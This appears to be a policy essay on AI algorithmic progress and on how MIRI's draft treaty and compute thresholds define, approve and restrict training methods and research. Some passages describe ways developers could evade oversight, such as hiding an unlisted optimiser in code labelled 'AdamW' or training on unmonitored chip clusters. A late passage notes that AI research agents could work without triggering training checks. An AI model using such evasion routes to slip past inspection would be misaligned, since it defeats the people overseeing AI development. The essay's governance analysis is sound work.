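These experiments were run far below frontier scale, and Moonshot did choose a variant of Muon for Kimi K2. Moonshot emphasises stability as well as speed, reporting that it trained the model on 15.5 trillion tokens without a loss spike, a sudden jump in error that can disrupt a run. An optimiser that makes a very large run possible could matter more than its measured speed suggests. But there is little evidence so far that the choice between AdamW and its alternatives changes a model's capabilities enough to justify regulating it.

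### Data curation

Better data may explain much of what researchers have called algorithmic progress. Millidge argued this in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025), and Patel and Han tested it directly in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026). They took one published model recipe and one public data collection for each year from 2019 to 2025, and trained models using the combinations of recipe and data. The oldest collection held about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. The newest came from scrapes of the whole web, from which a trained classifier picked out text likely to improve a model.

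At 10¹⁹ operations, the newest data alone improved efficiency by 12× and the newest model recipe alone by 3.7×. Combining them improved it by about 15× over six years, or 1.57× a year, which is well short of the 44× that multiplying the two gains would give.

Patel and Han doubt that the same ratio holds for frontier models. Small models have little capacity, so poor text harms their performance a lot. A large model may learn more from a bigger, less selective collection, especially if strict filtering would mean training it on the same pages dozens of times. Many improvements in model design also make very large runs possible without saving any operations, and this benefit can't appear in small experiments.

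In the sceptical blog post's rough calculation, better data also contributes more than better algorithms. Nanochat, a recent small model, matches GPT-2, from 2019, at about one six-hundredth of the training cost. The author guesses that cheaper hardware reduced the cost 6×, software optimisation 2.5×, better learning algorithms 5× and better data 8×. Algorithms and data together therefore reduced the compute needed about 40-fold in seven years, or 1.7× a year. The author admits to having no experience of training language models, but the result is close to Patel and Han's.

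These comparisons measure general ability, but curation can also change one particular skill, as Moonshot showed in October 2026 with Kimi K3.1 Pro. The company removed material about cyberattacks from both the mid-training data and the reinforcement-learning tasks, according to The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model*. The model scored 81.0% in a test of finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without these measures. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that the restricted model still did better than its predecessor.

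This is some of the best evidence for regulating data in its own right. The two versions were similar apart from the safety measures, so a compute threshold would probably treat them alike, even though one failed about twice as many of the hacking tasks as the other. The safety measures also had clear limits. Moonshot kept the model's general coding skills, which are useful for hacking too, and a score of 81% is still high. Since the company planned to publish the weights, others could also try to restore the missing skill by fine-tuning.

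### How quickly a fixed threshold loses its meaning

If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of r each year, the time it takes to fall tenfold is

t = log 10 / log r

At three times a year, t is about 2.1 years. A capability that took 10²⁶ operations at the start would then take 10²⁵, and a developer could reach it without coming near the US threshold. The estimates above give very different answers:

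| Yearly gain | Source | Time for 10²⁶ operations to become 10²⁵ |
|---|---|---|
| 60× | MIRI | 7 months |
| 10× | Epoch AI (Ho's guess) | 1 year |
| 3× | Ho and colleagues, rounded | 2.1 years |
| 2.1× | Gundlach and colleagues | 3.1 years |
| 1.57× | Patel and Han | 5.1 years |
| 1.3× | *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* | 8.8 years |

The rates don't all measure the same thing. The lowest leaves out better data, Chinchilla scaling and the transformer itself. The highest includes distillation, which lets a developer catch up with an existing model but doesn't show that anyone could have built the first such model with so little compute.

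If methods have improved threefold a year since the US threshold appeared in October 2023, a model that would have needed 10²⁶ operations then now needs about 3 × 10²⁴, roughly what Reflection used to pre-train Beam. At 1.3× a year, it would still need 4.4 × 10²⁵. Legislators who want to cover a fixed level of danger would have to lower the threshold in either case, but much sooner at the threefold rate. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that dangerous training could eventually fit on small clusters of chips that no one monitors.

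Erosion matters less if the aim is to cover whichever models are most advanced. The compute used to train the largest models has grown about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), so those models rise further above a fixed threshold each year. The law would still apply to them, but it would miss a growing number of models as capable as those it first covered.

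All of this assumes that a method helps equally at every scale. Suppose instead that a new architecture cuts the compute needed to train a model from 10²⁶ operations to 10²⁵, a 10× gain, and that the gain halves for each tenfold drop in the compute a model originally needed. A model that used to take 10²⁵ operations would then take 2 × 10²⁴, a 5× gain, but one that took 10²³ would still take 8 × 10²², a 1.25× gain. The architecture would undermine the US threshold and the EU's threshold for systemic risk, but barely affect the one the European Commission uses to identify general-purpose models. It would also do little for developers with small budgets.

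*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers an extreme case in which better algorithms bring no benefit until a developer has enough compute to use them. In that case, research advances alone could not bring dangerous capabilities within reach of someone with a few chips.

Scale-dependence also makes compute thresholds go out of date less regularly. Gundlach and colleagues point out that a series of ever-larger mixture-of-experts models seems to gain 63% in efficiency each year when compared with LSTMs, but nothing when compared with dense transformers, over which the advantage stays at 2×. Since developers already use dense transformers, the design lowers the compute they need only once, from 10²⁶ to 5 × 10²⁵. If most progress comes from rare inventions of this kind, a threshold could remain accurate for years and then become badly outdated within months, so lowering it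 on a fixed schedule would work poorly.

### Whether limits on compute would slow the invention of methods

Researchers need compute to test new methods, so limiting compute might slow their development. In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) examined 36 pre-training innovations used in two open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and estimated the operations and hardware used in the published experiments that developed each one. By his estimates, capping researchers at the compute used to train GPT-2, or at eight H100 chips, would have ruled out only about half of the innovations.

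Many important methods took little compute to develop. The experiments in the original transformer paper took about 4 × 10¹⁹ operations, on a machine with eight chips. Nine of the 36 innovations took almost no operations to develop, mostly because they carried out the same mathematics more efficiently and needed no full training run to confirm the result.

A cap on compute might block fewer inventions than Barnett estimates, because researchers would adapt by using less compute. But it might also block more, because he counted only published experiments, which leaves out failed attempts and later tests at larger scale. Those later tests matter if gains depend on scale, because a method that looks mediocre in a small experiment could be very valuable in a large one. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that limits on compute could slow both the discovery and the use of such methods.

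Developing new methods is also taking more compute. Among methods that needed a significant number of operations, that number rose about 2.5-fold a year, and on that trend the median would reach 10²⁴ by 2028. A cap at that level might then slow research noticeably. Existing compute thresholds would not, because they are not caps and the US threshold is 100 times higher.

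## Defining training methods by listing them

The most detailed legal definition of training methods is in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty that no government has adopted. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wrote it for the United States and China to sign first and other countries to join later. MIRI wants to halt progress towards superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at every mental task.

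The MIRI draft relies mainly on compute limits. It would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and require approval for those between 10²² and 10²⁴. But Scher and colleagues accept the estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year, so a fixed limit would allow steadily more capable models. The draft therefore regulates methods too, by limiting approved runs to listed techniques and restricting research into better ones. Article II defines "methods used to create frontier models" and gives seven examples.

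### What the seven examples cover

In a laboratory, "architectures" covers choices like the 256 experts per layer in Reflection's Beam, and larger changes like the fixed-size memory in most of Kimi K3's attention layers. "Optimizers" covers AdamW, AdamC and Muon. The definition sets no minimum size of change, so increasing the number of active experts from eight to nine produces a different architecture, as replacing the transformer would.

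The list also includes tokenisers, which affect efficiency. If a new tokeniser splits the same text into 10% fewer tokens, D in the formula C ≈ 6ND falls by 10%, and so does the compute needed to train on that text once. A larger vocabulary usually adds some parameters, which offsets part of the saving.

The definition covers data curation whatever its purpose, including a classifier that picks out instructive web pages, a script that deletes phone numbers, and Moonshot's removal of material on cyberattacks from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training data. It also covers curation that involves no programming, such as an employee's decision to leave out a website because of a copyright dispute.

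Data generation most obviously means synthetic data, such as the K2 Team's 10 trillion tokens, and the answers a teacher model writes in distillation. But the draft does not require a model to generate the data, so the term could also cover paying mathematicians to write worked solutions.

Parallelism strategies divide the work of training among many chips. Beam's 501.3 billion parameters take up about a terabyte at 16 bits each, and an H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a developer needs at least 13 chips just to hold them. A developer can put different layers on different chips, split each layer across several chips, or give copies of the model to separate groups of chips and train each copy on different data. These choices need not change what the model learns. They matter to MIRI because a strategy that worked well over slow connections would let a developer train on scattered chips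 that inspectors had not found.

The last example is training algorithms, such as those for reinforcement learning, which determine how many attempts the model makes at each task, how a verifier's score becomes a reward, and how much the parameters can change in response. Optimisers are also training algorithms, but the overlap is harmless because the definition treats all its examples alike.

### An open list with one exclusion

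The definition "includes but is not limited to" these examples, and it ends with a statement that developers may create new methods. An open list can cover those methods without being amended, whereas the Commission would have had to amend the closed list in the annex to the EU's 2021 proposal. However, anything unlisted has to fit the definition's opening phrase, "the broad set of methods used in AI development", which excludes very little. Even code review and software for tracking experiments fit it. A tribunal would probably limit the phrase to things that resemble the examples, but a tokeniser and a parallelism strategy have little in common except that developers use both in training.

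The word "frontier" doesn't narrow the definition either. The MIRI draft never defines "frontier model", and the opening phrase refers to AI development in general. So AdamW is a covered method even when a developer uses it to train a small model for phones. This does little harm, because the draft mostly uses compute thresholds to decide which models to regulate.

The definition expressly includes post-training. Otherwise, a developer could argue that pre-training "creates" a model and that later reinforcement learning only adapts it.

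It excludes methods that "do not change the parameters of a trained model, such as prompting". Prompting means writing better instructions for a finished model. This exclusion is practical because anyone with access to a chatbot can invent a new prompt, so a rule that covered prompting would apply to more than a billion people.

Read literally, though, the exclusion would remove much of the list, because neither filtering web pages nor designing a tokeniser changes a model's parameters. The exclusion makes sense only if it is limited to methods applied to a model after training. Scher and colleagues probably meant this, because the exclusion is in the same sentence as post-training and the literal reading would make several of their examples pointless. They could remove the doubt by excluding "methods applied only to a trained model that leave its parameters unchanged".

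### The separate definition of a training run

The draft's compute thresholds apply to training runs. Article II defines a training run as any computational process that optimises an AI's parameters using "gradient-based or other search/learning methods". Ordinary pre-training is gradient-based, while search methods try many sets of parameters and keep the best.

The two definitions do not cover the same activities. Data generation is a method, but generating synthetic text does not optimise any parameters, so the operations it uses probably don't count towards the thresholds. If so, a developer could use 9 × 10²³ FLOP for training and another 5 × 10²³ to generate the data without exceeding the limit of 10²⁴. Under the European Commission's counting rules, the total would be 1.4 × 10²⁴. Operations used to generate attempts at a task during reinforcement learning probably do count, because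 the MIRI draft names reinforcement learning as a kind of training run.

The draft also describes parameters as belonging to a neural network, so a huge search that evolved ordinary computer programs would not count as a training run, however capable the resulting program was. Scher and colleagues want to be able to restrict research into other approaches, including fast genetic algorithms, but the compute thresholds would not apply to those approaches.

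Mid-training causes a more immediate problem. The draft prohibits post-training runs above 10²³ FLOP, a tenth of the general limit, and treats pre-training as ending when "task- or domain-specific adaptation" begins. Suppose a developer uses 5 × 10²³ FLOP on broad text and then 1.5 × 10²³ on carefully chosen mathematics and code. If both stages are pre-training, they total 6.5 × 10²³ and the developer needs approval. If the second stage is adaptation, it is a post-training run above 10²³ and is prohibited. Scher and colleagues say they meant the lower limit for models that already existed when the agreement took effect, but the article applies it to any post-training run.

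### Hard cases for the parameter rule

An adapter lets a developer fine-tune a model without altering its original parameters. In the most common kind, the developer freezes a matrix W, trains two much smaller matrices A and B, and adds their product to W:

W′ = W + BA

If W is 10,000 × 10,000, it has 100 million parameters. If B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, the adapter has only 320,000. A developer could argue that this method is exempt because W never changes. The argument should fail, because the draft defines post-training as a training run after pre-training, which includes training the adapter, and the definition of methods includes post-training. If the method were exempt, coverage would depend on how the developer stores the model, since the developer can save W′ as a single matrix without changing the model's outputs.

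Merging two models by taking a plain average of their weights is a covered method because it changes parameters, but it is not a training run because it involves no learning or search. Merging becomes a training run if the developer tries many mixtures and keeps the one that scores best. Either way, the draft does not specify whether the compute used to train the original models counts towards the merged model's total.

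Quantisation, which stores each parameter less precisely, also changes the parameters, so on a literal reading it is a covered method. This is an odd result, because quantisation mainly saves memory and usually makes a model slightly worse. Simple rounding is not a training run, but some versions of quantisation are a form of optimisation, because they use sample data to choose how to round each parameter so that the model's outputs change as little as possible.

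Some models keep updating their weights as they work on a task, which is clearly both a covered method and a training run. The draft leaves open how to count these updates. If a service uses 10¹⁸ FLOP to update a model in each of 200,000 sessions, the total is 2 × 10²³ FLOP, twice the limit for a post-training run. But if each session counts as a separate run, none is large enough to need approval.

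Models with a fixed-size memory, like Kimi K3, raise a stranger problem. In some designs of this type, the memory is a matrix S. For each token, the model calculates two lists of numbers, a key k and a value v, and updates the memory:

S ← S − η(Sk − v)kᵀ

This is one step of gradient descent, with step size η, on the squared error between v and what the memory returns for k. The draft defines parameters as "specifications of the propagation of information through a neural network", and S fits that description because it determines how the model handles later tokens. On this reading, a model that processes a long document carries out a training run. A tribunal would surely reject that reading because the memory disappears when the conversation ends, but the definition doesn't require parameters to last. Adding that requirement would solve the problem.

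Retrieval is easier to classify. The exclusion covers a system that looks up documents and adds them to the prompt, because this does not change the model's parameters. It would not cover training the model to search better, or training an architecture with retrieval built in.

Agent scaffolding is software that lets a model use tools, make plans and call itself repeatedly. It too leaves the parameters unchanged, so it is exempt when a customer uses it. But a developer can also use it to produce thousands of successful attempts at programming tasks and then train on them. The draft covers that use as part of data generation, but it isn't clear whether someone who improves the scaffolding without knowing how others will use it has improved a covered method.

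Hyperparameters are settings that a developer chooses before training, such as the learning rate. To find good ones, developers train many small models with different settings, much as Reflection did with its ladder. The draft's examples of training runs include "large-scale hyperparameter searches that update parameters", but it does not define "large-scale". If a search that trains 200 models with 10²⁰ FLOP each counts as "large-scale", it is a single run of 2 × 10²² FLOP and needs approval. Otherwise, it is 200 separate runs, none of which needs approval. A search for the best settings for operating a finished model is exempt because it changes no parameters.

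The wording is least clear about faster low-level code, which tells a chip how to carry out each calculation. Better code can produce exactly the same parameters in less time with the same number of operations. It could be a covered method because it resembles a parallelism strategy and the list is not exhaustive. But programmers also write such code for running finished models and for weather simulations.

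This gap matters to MIRI's plan, which would leave clusters of up to 16 H100 chips outside monitored facilities. Scher and colleagues calculate that a 16-chip cluster running at half its peak speed would need about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. Code that raised the speed to three quarters of the peak would cut those times to five days and 16 months. Several innovations in Barnett's study were of this kind.

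### A definition that the operative articles do not use

The draft defines "methods used to create frontier models" broadly, but doesn't use the term in Articles IV and VIII, where the definition would matter. Article IV requires inspectors to check that training code uses only approved "AI techniques". Article VIII restricts research into improvements to "methods for training general-purpose AI systems" if the improvements would greatly increase capabilities or reduce the compute needed.

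The mismatch is probably left over from an earlier version, *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. That version defines methods in the same words but has no list of approved techniques. Its Article VIII restricted "improvements to the methods used to create frontier models, as defined in Article II", if they would improve capabilities or efficiency. When Scher and colleagues narrowed the restriction on research, they replaced that phrase but kept its definition.

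This would matter if governments adopted the text. Lawyers normally assume that different words in a treaty mean different things, so a country could argue that "methods for training" is narrower than the defined term. A new architecture is not naturally a method for training, yet Scher and colleagues give the transformer architecture as a leading example of the advances they want to prevent.

Data curation could fall outside Article IV for a similar reason. Developers often filter their data in separate pipelines, months before training starts, so an inspector who reads only the training code may find no trace of the filtering. The developer must also give officials access to the training data, but officials can't always tell from the finished data how the developer selected it. Under the draft, US and Chinese inspectors must both approve each run, so a run could not start if they disagreed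 about whether curation is an "AI technique".

The earlier version also had a mismatch between its restriction and its definition of training methods. The restriction covered improvements to the efficiency of "AI development, deployment, or use". According to the notes, a ban would have to cover better algorithms for inference as well as training, and the treaty uses these words because the line between such categories may blur as AI changes. But a better way of running a finished model usually leaves its parameters unchanged, so it did not meet the definition. The words "deployment, or use" could therefore apply only to methods such as quantisation, or to architectures that need less compute to run.

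MIRI has kept working on the draft without fixing this. It later named the compute thresholds, such as "Strict Threshold" for 10²⁴ FLOP, and changed "banned" research to "prohibited" research, but left the definition of methods unchanged. MIRI's *Summary*, from May 2026, quotes the wording of Article VIII but does not mention the definition. The conference version, which Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) published under the same title in July, leaves out the treaty text. The simplest correction would be to use the defined term in both articles and keep Article VIII's conditions about capabilities and compute.

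### Definitions based on effects

Those conditions are effect-based, meaning they depend on what a technique achieves. An older proposal, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), relies on effects almost entirely. It would prohibit AI systems above a compute threshold, initially 10²⁴ FLOP. It defines an "algorithmic improvement" as an advance in "algorithms, methodologies, architectures, or techniques" that either reduces the compute, data, time or cost of developing advanced AI or improves AI capabilities. The four nouns could describe almost any method, so the result determines what is covered.

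This definition is also unused. The treaty's article on revising its thresholds refers instead to "algorithmic progress and other improvements", with new prompting techniques as an example. The unused definition matters less here than in the MIRI draft, because the treaty would not restrict research into new methods. It mentions progress only as a reason to review the thresholds every year.

The two definitions often give different results for the hard cases. An effect-based definition covers only advances, so the right-hand column shows whether it would cover a new and better version of each technique.

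| Technique | Covered method in the MIRI draft? | "Algorithmic improvement" in the compute-cap treaty? |
|---|---|---|
| Adapters | Yes, as post-training | Yes, if fine-tuning becomes cheaper or works better |
| Merging | Yes | Yes, if the merged model is more capable |
| Quantisation | Yes, read literally | Probably not, if it only makes the model cheaper to run |
| Training during use | Yes | Yes, if the model becomes more capable |
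| Retrieval | No | Yes, if it improves capabilities |
| Agent scaffolding | No, unless it produces training data | Yes, if it improves capabilities |
| Hyperparameter search | Probably, as a training method | Yes, if it finds good settings with less compute |
| Faster low-level code | Unclear | Yes, if it reduces training time |

The compute-cap treaty's definition fits the danger better. It leaves out quantisation that only saves memory, and it includes scaffolding, which can make an existing model much more useful for a harmful task. It also settles whether low-level code is covered, because it mentions time as well as compute. It would still apply to AI built without neural networks, whereas MIRI's parameter rule may make no sense for a system that has no parameters.

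The main advantage of a list is that people can tell whether the law covers their work before they start. An engineer who plans to change an optimiser can see that "optimizers" is on MIRI's list. Under an effect-based definition, she would first have to know whether the new optimiser is better, and the usual way to find out is to train models with it. If the law prohibits improvements, that test may itself be illegal. The exclusion in MIRI's definition gives similar certainty to people who work only on prompts.

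Effects are also hard to measure fairly. Wen and colleagues found that many earlier papers compared new optimisers with a poorly tuned AdamW. If a developer reports that a new optimiser reaches the same error as AdamW with half the compute, most of that gain may disappear when AdamW is tuned properly. Small experiments may also greatly understate how much a new architecture helps at frontier scale.

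The minimum size of effect is just as important. The compute-cap treaty and the earlier MIRI version set no minimum, so even a 1% saving would qualify. The current MIRI draft requires an improvement that would "significantly increase" capabilities or "dramatically reduce" compute. The transformer would clearly qualify, and a 1.1× gain from an optimiser probably would not. The roughly twofold gain from a mixture of experts might or might not qualify. A numerical threshold would be clearer, but only if the law also stated the performance measure, the amount of compute and the existing method for comparison.

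A definition can combine a list with an effect test, as Article VIII of the earlier version did. Under this combined definition, a student who tries a slightly different architecture and gains nothing has not made a restricted improvement, and a researcher who works only on retrieval knows in advance that the restriction does not apply. However, a technique outside the list is not covered, no matter how large its effect. Leaving the list open reduces that risk, but people working on anything it doesn't mention then lose most of the certainty that a list is meant to provide.

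## Approving some techniques and restricting research on others

The draft agreement proposed by MIRI would use a method-based definition to prohibit some training, under Article IV, and some research, under Article VIII.

| Training run | Rule in Article IV |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No report or approval, and any technique |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Advance report, approval from US and Chinese inspectors, approved techniques only |
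| Above 10²⁴ FLOP, or above 10²³ for post-training | Prohibited |

These limits are low by current standards. Reflection used 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to pre-train Beam, more than three times the maximum. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models above 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025. They chose that limit because they expect models below it to be safe with current methods, and even with somewhat better ones. They would rather limit capabilities directly, but nobody can reliably predict capabilities before training.

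Under the draft, an international agency, the Coalition Technical Body, would keep the list of approved techniques, called the AI Technique Whitelist. The agency could also make exceptions for work it considers safe, such as medical technology and self-driving cars, even above 10²⁴ FLOP. The draft does not include a first version of the list.

### One training run with a new optimiser

Suppose a US company wants to train a model with 10 billion parameters on 5 trillion tokens. That takes 6 × 10¹⁰ × (5 × 10¹²) = 3 × 10²³ FLOP, so the run needs approval. The company has invented an optimiser that, in small tests, matched a well-tuned AdamW with 30% fewer operations. Each test took about 10¹⁹ FLOP, far too little to need approval under Article IV. Suppose also that officials consider a 30% saving too small for Article VIII to restrict.

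The company may therefore invent the optimiser but can't use it in this run, because it isn't on the list. The company can instead train with AdamW, if AdamW is listed, or ask the agency to add the new optimiser. Article IV sets no criteria for adding a technique and no deadline for a decision.

The agency would want to know how much the optimiser helps at 3 × 10²³ FLOP. The company can't run that experiment, because it would use an unlisted technique above 10²² FLOP. Smaller tests could mislead in either direction, because in the studies described earlier, the advantage of new optimisers shrank as models grew, while the transformer's advantage increased. An exception might help, but the draft only mentions exceptions that relax the compute limit or the approval process, not the list.

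What the company wants also conflicts with the purpose of the list. Scher and colleagues want to stop models from becoming more capable at a given amount of compute, so the more compute the optimiser saves, the weaker the case for approving it.

If the agency adds the optimiser, the US government must report the run before it starts and supply all the training code and data and an estimate of the FLOP. Agency staff examine the data under supervision, with a log of who looked at what, and can refuse the run if they don't get enough access. They also approve in advance a set of small changes that the company may make during training. The company has reason to choose that set carefully, because the draft doesn't explain how to get approval for a change that nobody foresaw. For example, when a model's error suddenly jumps, developers often go back to a saved copy and lower the learning rate.

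US and Chinese inspectors then visit the site and compare the code with the list before giving written approval. Either country's inspectors can refuse approval or demand changes. They may not remove data or storage devices, but Chinese officials will have read the code for an American company's new optimiser. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that verification could leak sensitive information.

During training, the agency can ask for copies of the unfinished model and order a pause if it sees worrying abilities or behaviour. Afterwards it can test the finished model and use the results to revise the thresholds. If the new optimiser made the model unusually capable for its compute, the agency might lower the limit for everyone.

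The company might instead hide the new optimiser in code labelled "AdamW". If inspectors noticed, they would treat it as evidence of restricted research as well as mislabelling, because Scher and colleagues regard a novel technique in a monitored run as such evidence. Article II also presumes that unauthorised development in breach of Article IV's limits aims at superintelligence. That presumption could support sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotage or military action against the facility. Any such action would have to be necessary and proportionate, and a 30% saving would hardly justify it, but the presumption applies even to small breaches.

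The effect of an approved list depends largely on how specific its entries are. An entry for "gradient-based optimisers" would already permit a new optimiser of that kind. An entry for "AdamW" would exclude the new optimiser but permit AdamW with any learning rate, although Wen and colleagues doubled a small model's training speed by changing that setting alone. An entry that also fixed the settings would prevent such unapproved changes, but developers would then need approval for routine tuning.

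### Significant increases and dramatic reductions

Article VIII has no compute minimum, so it applies to the company's small tests as well. It lists four kinds of restricted research:

- improvements to training methods for general-purpose AI, if they pass a test of size
- ways to train on scattered chips outside monitored facilities, or to evade the compute thresholds
- advances in manufacturing AI chips
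- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips

Improvements to training methods are on the list only if they "significantly increase" capabilities towards superintelligence or "dramatically reduce" the compute needed. The other entries have no size threshold, so the list covers a 1% gain in chip efficiency but not a 1% gain in optimiser efficiency.

The draft doesn't quantify either phrase, and a strict reading would leave out much of what worries Scher and colleagues, who want to stop the slow accumulation of improvements as well as sudden breakthroughs. Twelve improvements of 1.1× each, none of them dramatic, would give 1.1¹² ≈ 3.1× if they multiplied fully, which is about a year's progress at the rate Scher and colleagues assume. Their commentary is broader than the article. It describes a ban on all research that might make AI more capable or more efficient to train, and it includes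 better inference algorithms, whereas the article mentions only training methods.

The approved-techniques list partly prevents small improvements from accumulating, since a developer can't use even a small improvement in a training run above 10²² FLOP until the agency lists it. Nothing prevents them from accumulating in runs below that level.

The agency's Research Controls division would sort restricted research into two classes. Controlled research may continue, but governments must monitor it and make it available to the division. Governments must prevent banned research, and may not fund, host, supervise, teach or publish it. The ban covers many activities because a project can cross borders, for example when a company in one country employs someone in another to operate chips in a third. The article gives no criterion for deciding which class a project belongs in.

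### A medical method that improves general models

Article VIII exempts research on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis, if it does not advance general abilities. Suppose a hospital trains a 3-billion-parameter model on 200 billion tokens of medical text. This takes 3.6 × 10²¹ FLOP, so the hospital needs no approval. Its researchers build a classifier that keeps passages explaining why a diagnosis follows from the evidence and discards those that only state the diagnosis. The medical model improves greatly. When the researchers later use the classifier to filter ordinary web pages, a general model reaches its usual score with a quarter of the compute.

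The hospital's purpose was medical throughout, but the exemption also depends on the research's effect. If that means the model's effect, the research is exempt, because the model can do nothing outside medicine. If it means the method's effect, the research loses its exemption once someone tries the classifier on web pages.

The draft also states the condition in two ways. One sentence exempts application-specific research unless it advances general abilities "toward ASI levels" (ASI is artificial superintelligence). Another encourages such research only if it "does not advance general cognitive capabilities" at all. A fourfold saving on a small general model fails the second condition but arguably meets the first. The first should probably prevail, since the article restricts only research that would materially advance towards superintelligence. The hospital's lawyers would still have to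 argue that the saving isn't a "dramatic" reduction in compute.

Article IX would require each country to set up secure ways to report and contain accidental discoveries. The hospital could report the classifier, but the draft does not explain whether it could keep using it. Classifying the work as controlled would be the sensible answer, because the hospital could continue while officials monitored it. If the division banned the work, the hospital could not publish even its medical results in full, because the paper would have to describe the classifier.

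The exemption also gives the hospital a reason not to test its method on general text. Avoiding the test would protect the hospital legally but would not serve the treaty's purpose, because any reader of the medical paper could run it. Methods for choosing text that explains its reasoning carry over easily to other subjects, whereas a method for labelling X-rays may not. Exempting uses would be clearer than exempting research. Anyone could then use the classifier to train medical models, but not general ones. This would give the hospital certainty but would not keep the method secret.

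### Why restrict research at all

Scher and colleagues say that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but they give three reasons for making an exception. First, the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, in about four years an unmonitored 16-chip cluster could take little more than a week to train a model as capable as one that takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train now. Eventually consumer computers would be enough. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor those, and they think it would be wrong to try. Second, a breakthrough as large as the transformer could come with little warning. Third, a different approach to AI might need very little compute from the start.

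*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) gives some support to the first of these reasons. It examines the enforcement measures in eight proposals for international AI agreements and concludes that, as the compute needed for a violation fell, inspectors could still monitor known facilities and track new chips but could no longer find hidden chips. Satellites reliably detect sites with about 10,000 H100 chips or more, but may miss smaller ones. This evidence shows that compute limits weaken as methods improve, but not that governments could stop the methods from improving.

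The most obvious objection is that restricting research would sacrifice benefits. Scher and colleagues concede this, but reply that people could keep using existing models, application-specific research would continue, and even a 10% chance of human extinction is unacceptable. Readers who think the chance is far smaller will weigh this differently. Scher and colleagues also assume that useful narrow research can go ahead without improving general models, which the hospital case puts in doubt.

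The restrictions can be criticised as vague, but the Research Controls division would interpret them and answer researchers' questions, and negotiators would settle many details later. This is normal for a treaty but less satisfactory for a researcher, because Article IX requires governments to punish violations, and Scher and colleagues think the penalties may need to be severe. A researcher who asks for a ruling must also disclose an unpublished idea to an office where every member country has a representative.

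Scher and colleagues don't directly address the objection about freedom of speech and inquiry. A ban on teaching and publishing stops people from explaining ideas as well as from building models. Their closest answer is to concerns about authoritarianism. They argue that whoever controlled a superintelligence, perhaps fewer than ten people, would have far more power than the agreement gives governments, and that narrow legal powers and shared international control would limit abuse. A scientist could accept all of that and still object to needing a government's permission to publish.

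The last objection is that nobody could check compliance, and the reply to it is more detailed. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps hundreds are critical to frontier development. Governments could interview them, track where they work, place auditors in high-risk organisations and protect whistleblowers. They could also offer other work, as an international centre founded in 1994 did for former Soviet weapons scientists. Scher and colleagues admit that a few people pursuing a new approach on ordinary computers might escape notice. Of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare, only two include monitoring researchers' employment, and Scher co-wrote both.

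This plan also relies on people doing the research. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues thought existing models did not obviously seem able to do much by themselves to advance the creation of superintelligence. Models now do a growing share of the leading laboratories' research, which makes that assumption doubtful. A data centre could run thousands of AI research agents without training anything, so a check for prohibited training would find nothing, and there would be few researchers to interview.

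### Precedents for controlling knowledge

Scher and colleagues cite precedents for research restrictions, mostly from US law. They say a precedent shows that a measure is feasible, not that it will work.

The closest precedent is the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which created a category called Restricted Data. Information about making nuclear weapons or fissile material is secret from the moment anyone, including a private citizen, creates it, unless officials release it. But this category is defined by subject matter, and a physicist can tell whether a document is about bomb design, whereas Article VIII's main category depends on how much an improvement helps. Also, the US government had recently built the bomb in secret in 1946 and held most of the relevant knowledge, while companies and universities in many countries already share knowledge of AI training.

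It is also uncertain whether the US Constitution allows the government to impose this kind of secrecy on private citizens. In 1979 the government sued *The Progressive*, a magazine that planned to explain how a hydrogen bomb works. A district judge temporarily blocked publication, giving great weight to the danger of nuclear war. The government dropped the case after similar information appeared elsewhere, so the Supreme Court never ruled. To defend a ban on publishing AI methods, the government would probably have to show a comparable danger, and experts disagree about how dangerous AI research is.

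Until 1996 the United States classified encryption as a munition and required a licence to export it. Encryption is in one respect a better match, because like an optimiser it consists of mathematics and code, and private researchers developed much of it. However, the rules controlled exports and did not prohibit domestic research, and the encryption program PGP spread abroad despite them. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code. The government can still restrict code in some cases, but it must justify the restriction.

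The "deemed export" rule treats sharing controlled technology with a foreign national inside the United States as an export. It would affect AI laboratories considerably, because they employ people from many countries. It could limit who works on a technique but would not stop all work on it, because two American citizens could still work on it together, and the rule generally exempts published information and academic research intended for publication.

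The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 can stop a single technique by letting agencies order a patent applicant not to disclose the invention or even use it. Scher and colleagues report hundreds of such orders for cryptography. The government can issue an order only after the inventor applies for a patent, so the company with the new optimiser could avoid the Act by keeping its method a trade secret.

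Only one of their main examples concerns limits on experiments more than limits on disclosure. At the Asilomar conference in 1975, biologists agreed on guidelines that ruled out some recombinant DNA work, such as cloning DNA from highly dangerous pathogens. The guidelines specified materials, so a biologist knew before starting whether an experiment was acceptable. But they were voluntary, and following them meant giving up a few experiments, not the main aim of the field.

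### Recursive self-improvement and who does the research

US Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* reports that the bill would pause work on systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations until a new federal department had set safety rules. It would also permanently ban superintelligence and restrict systems that could help to create it. The House and Senate versions are in committee, and Sanders plans to revive the proposal in January, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*.

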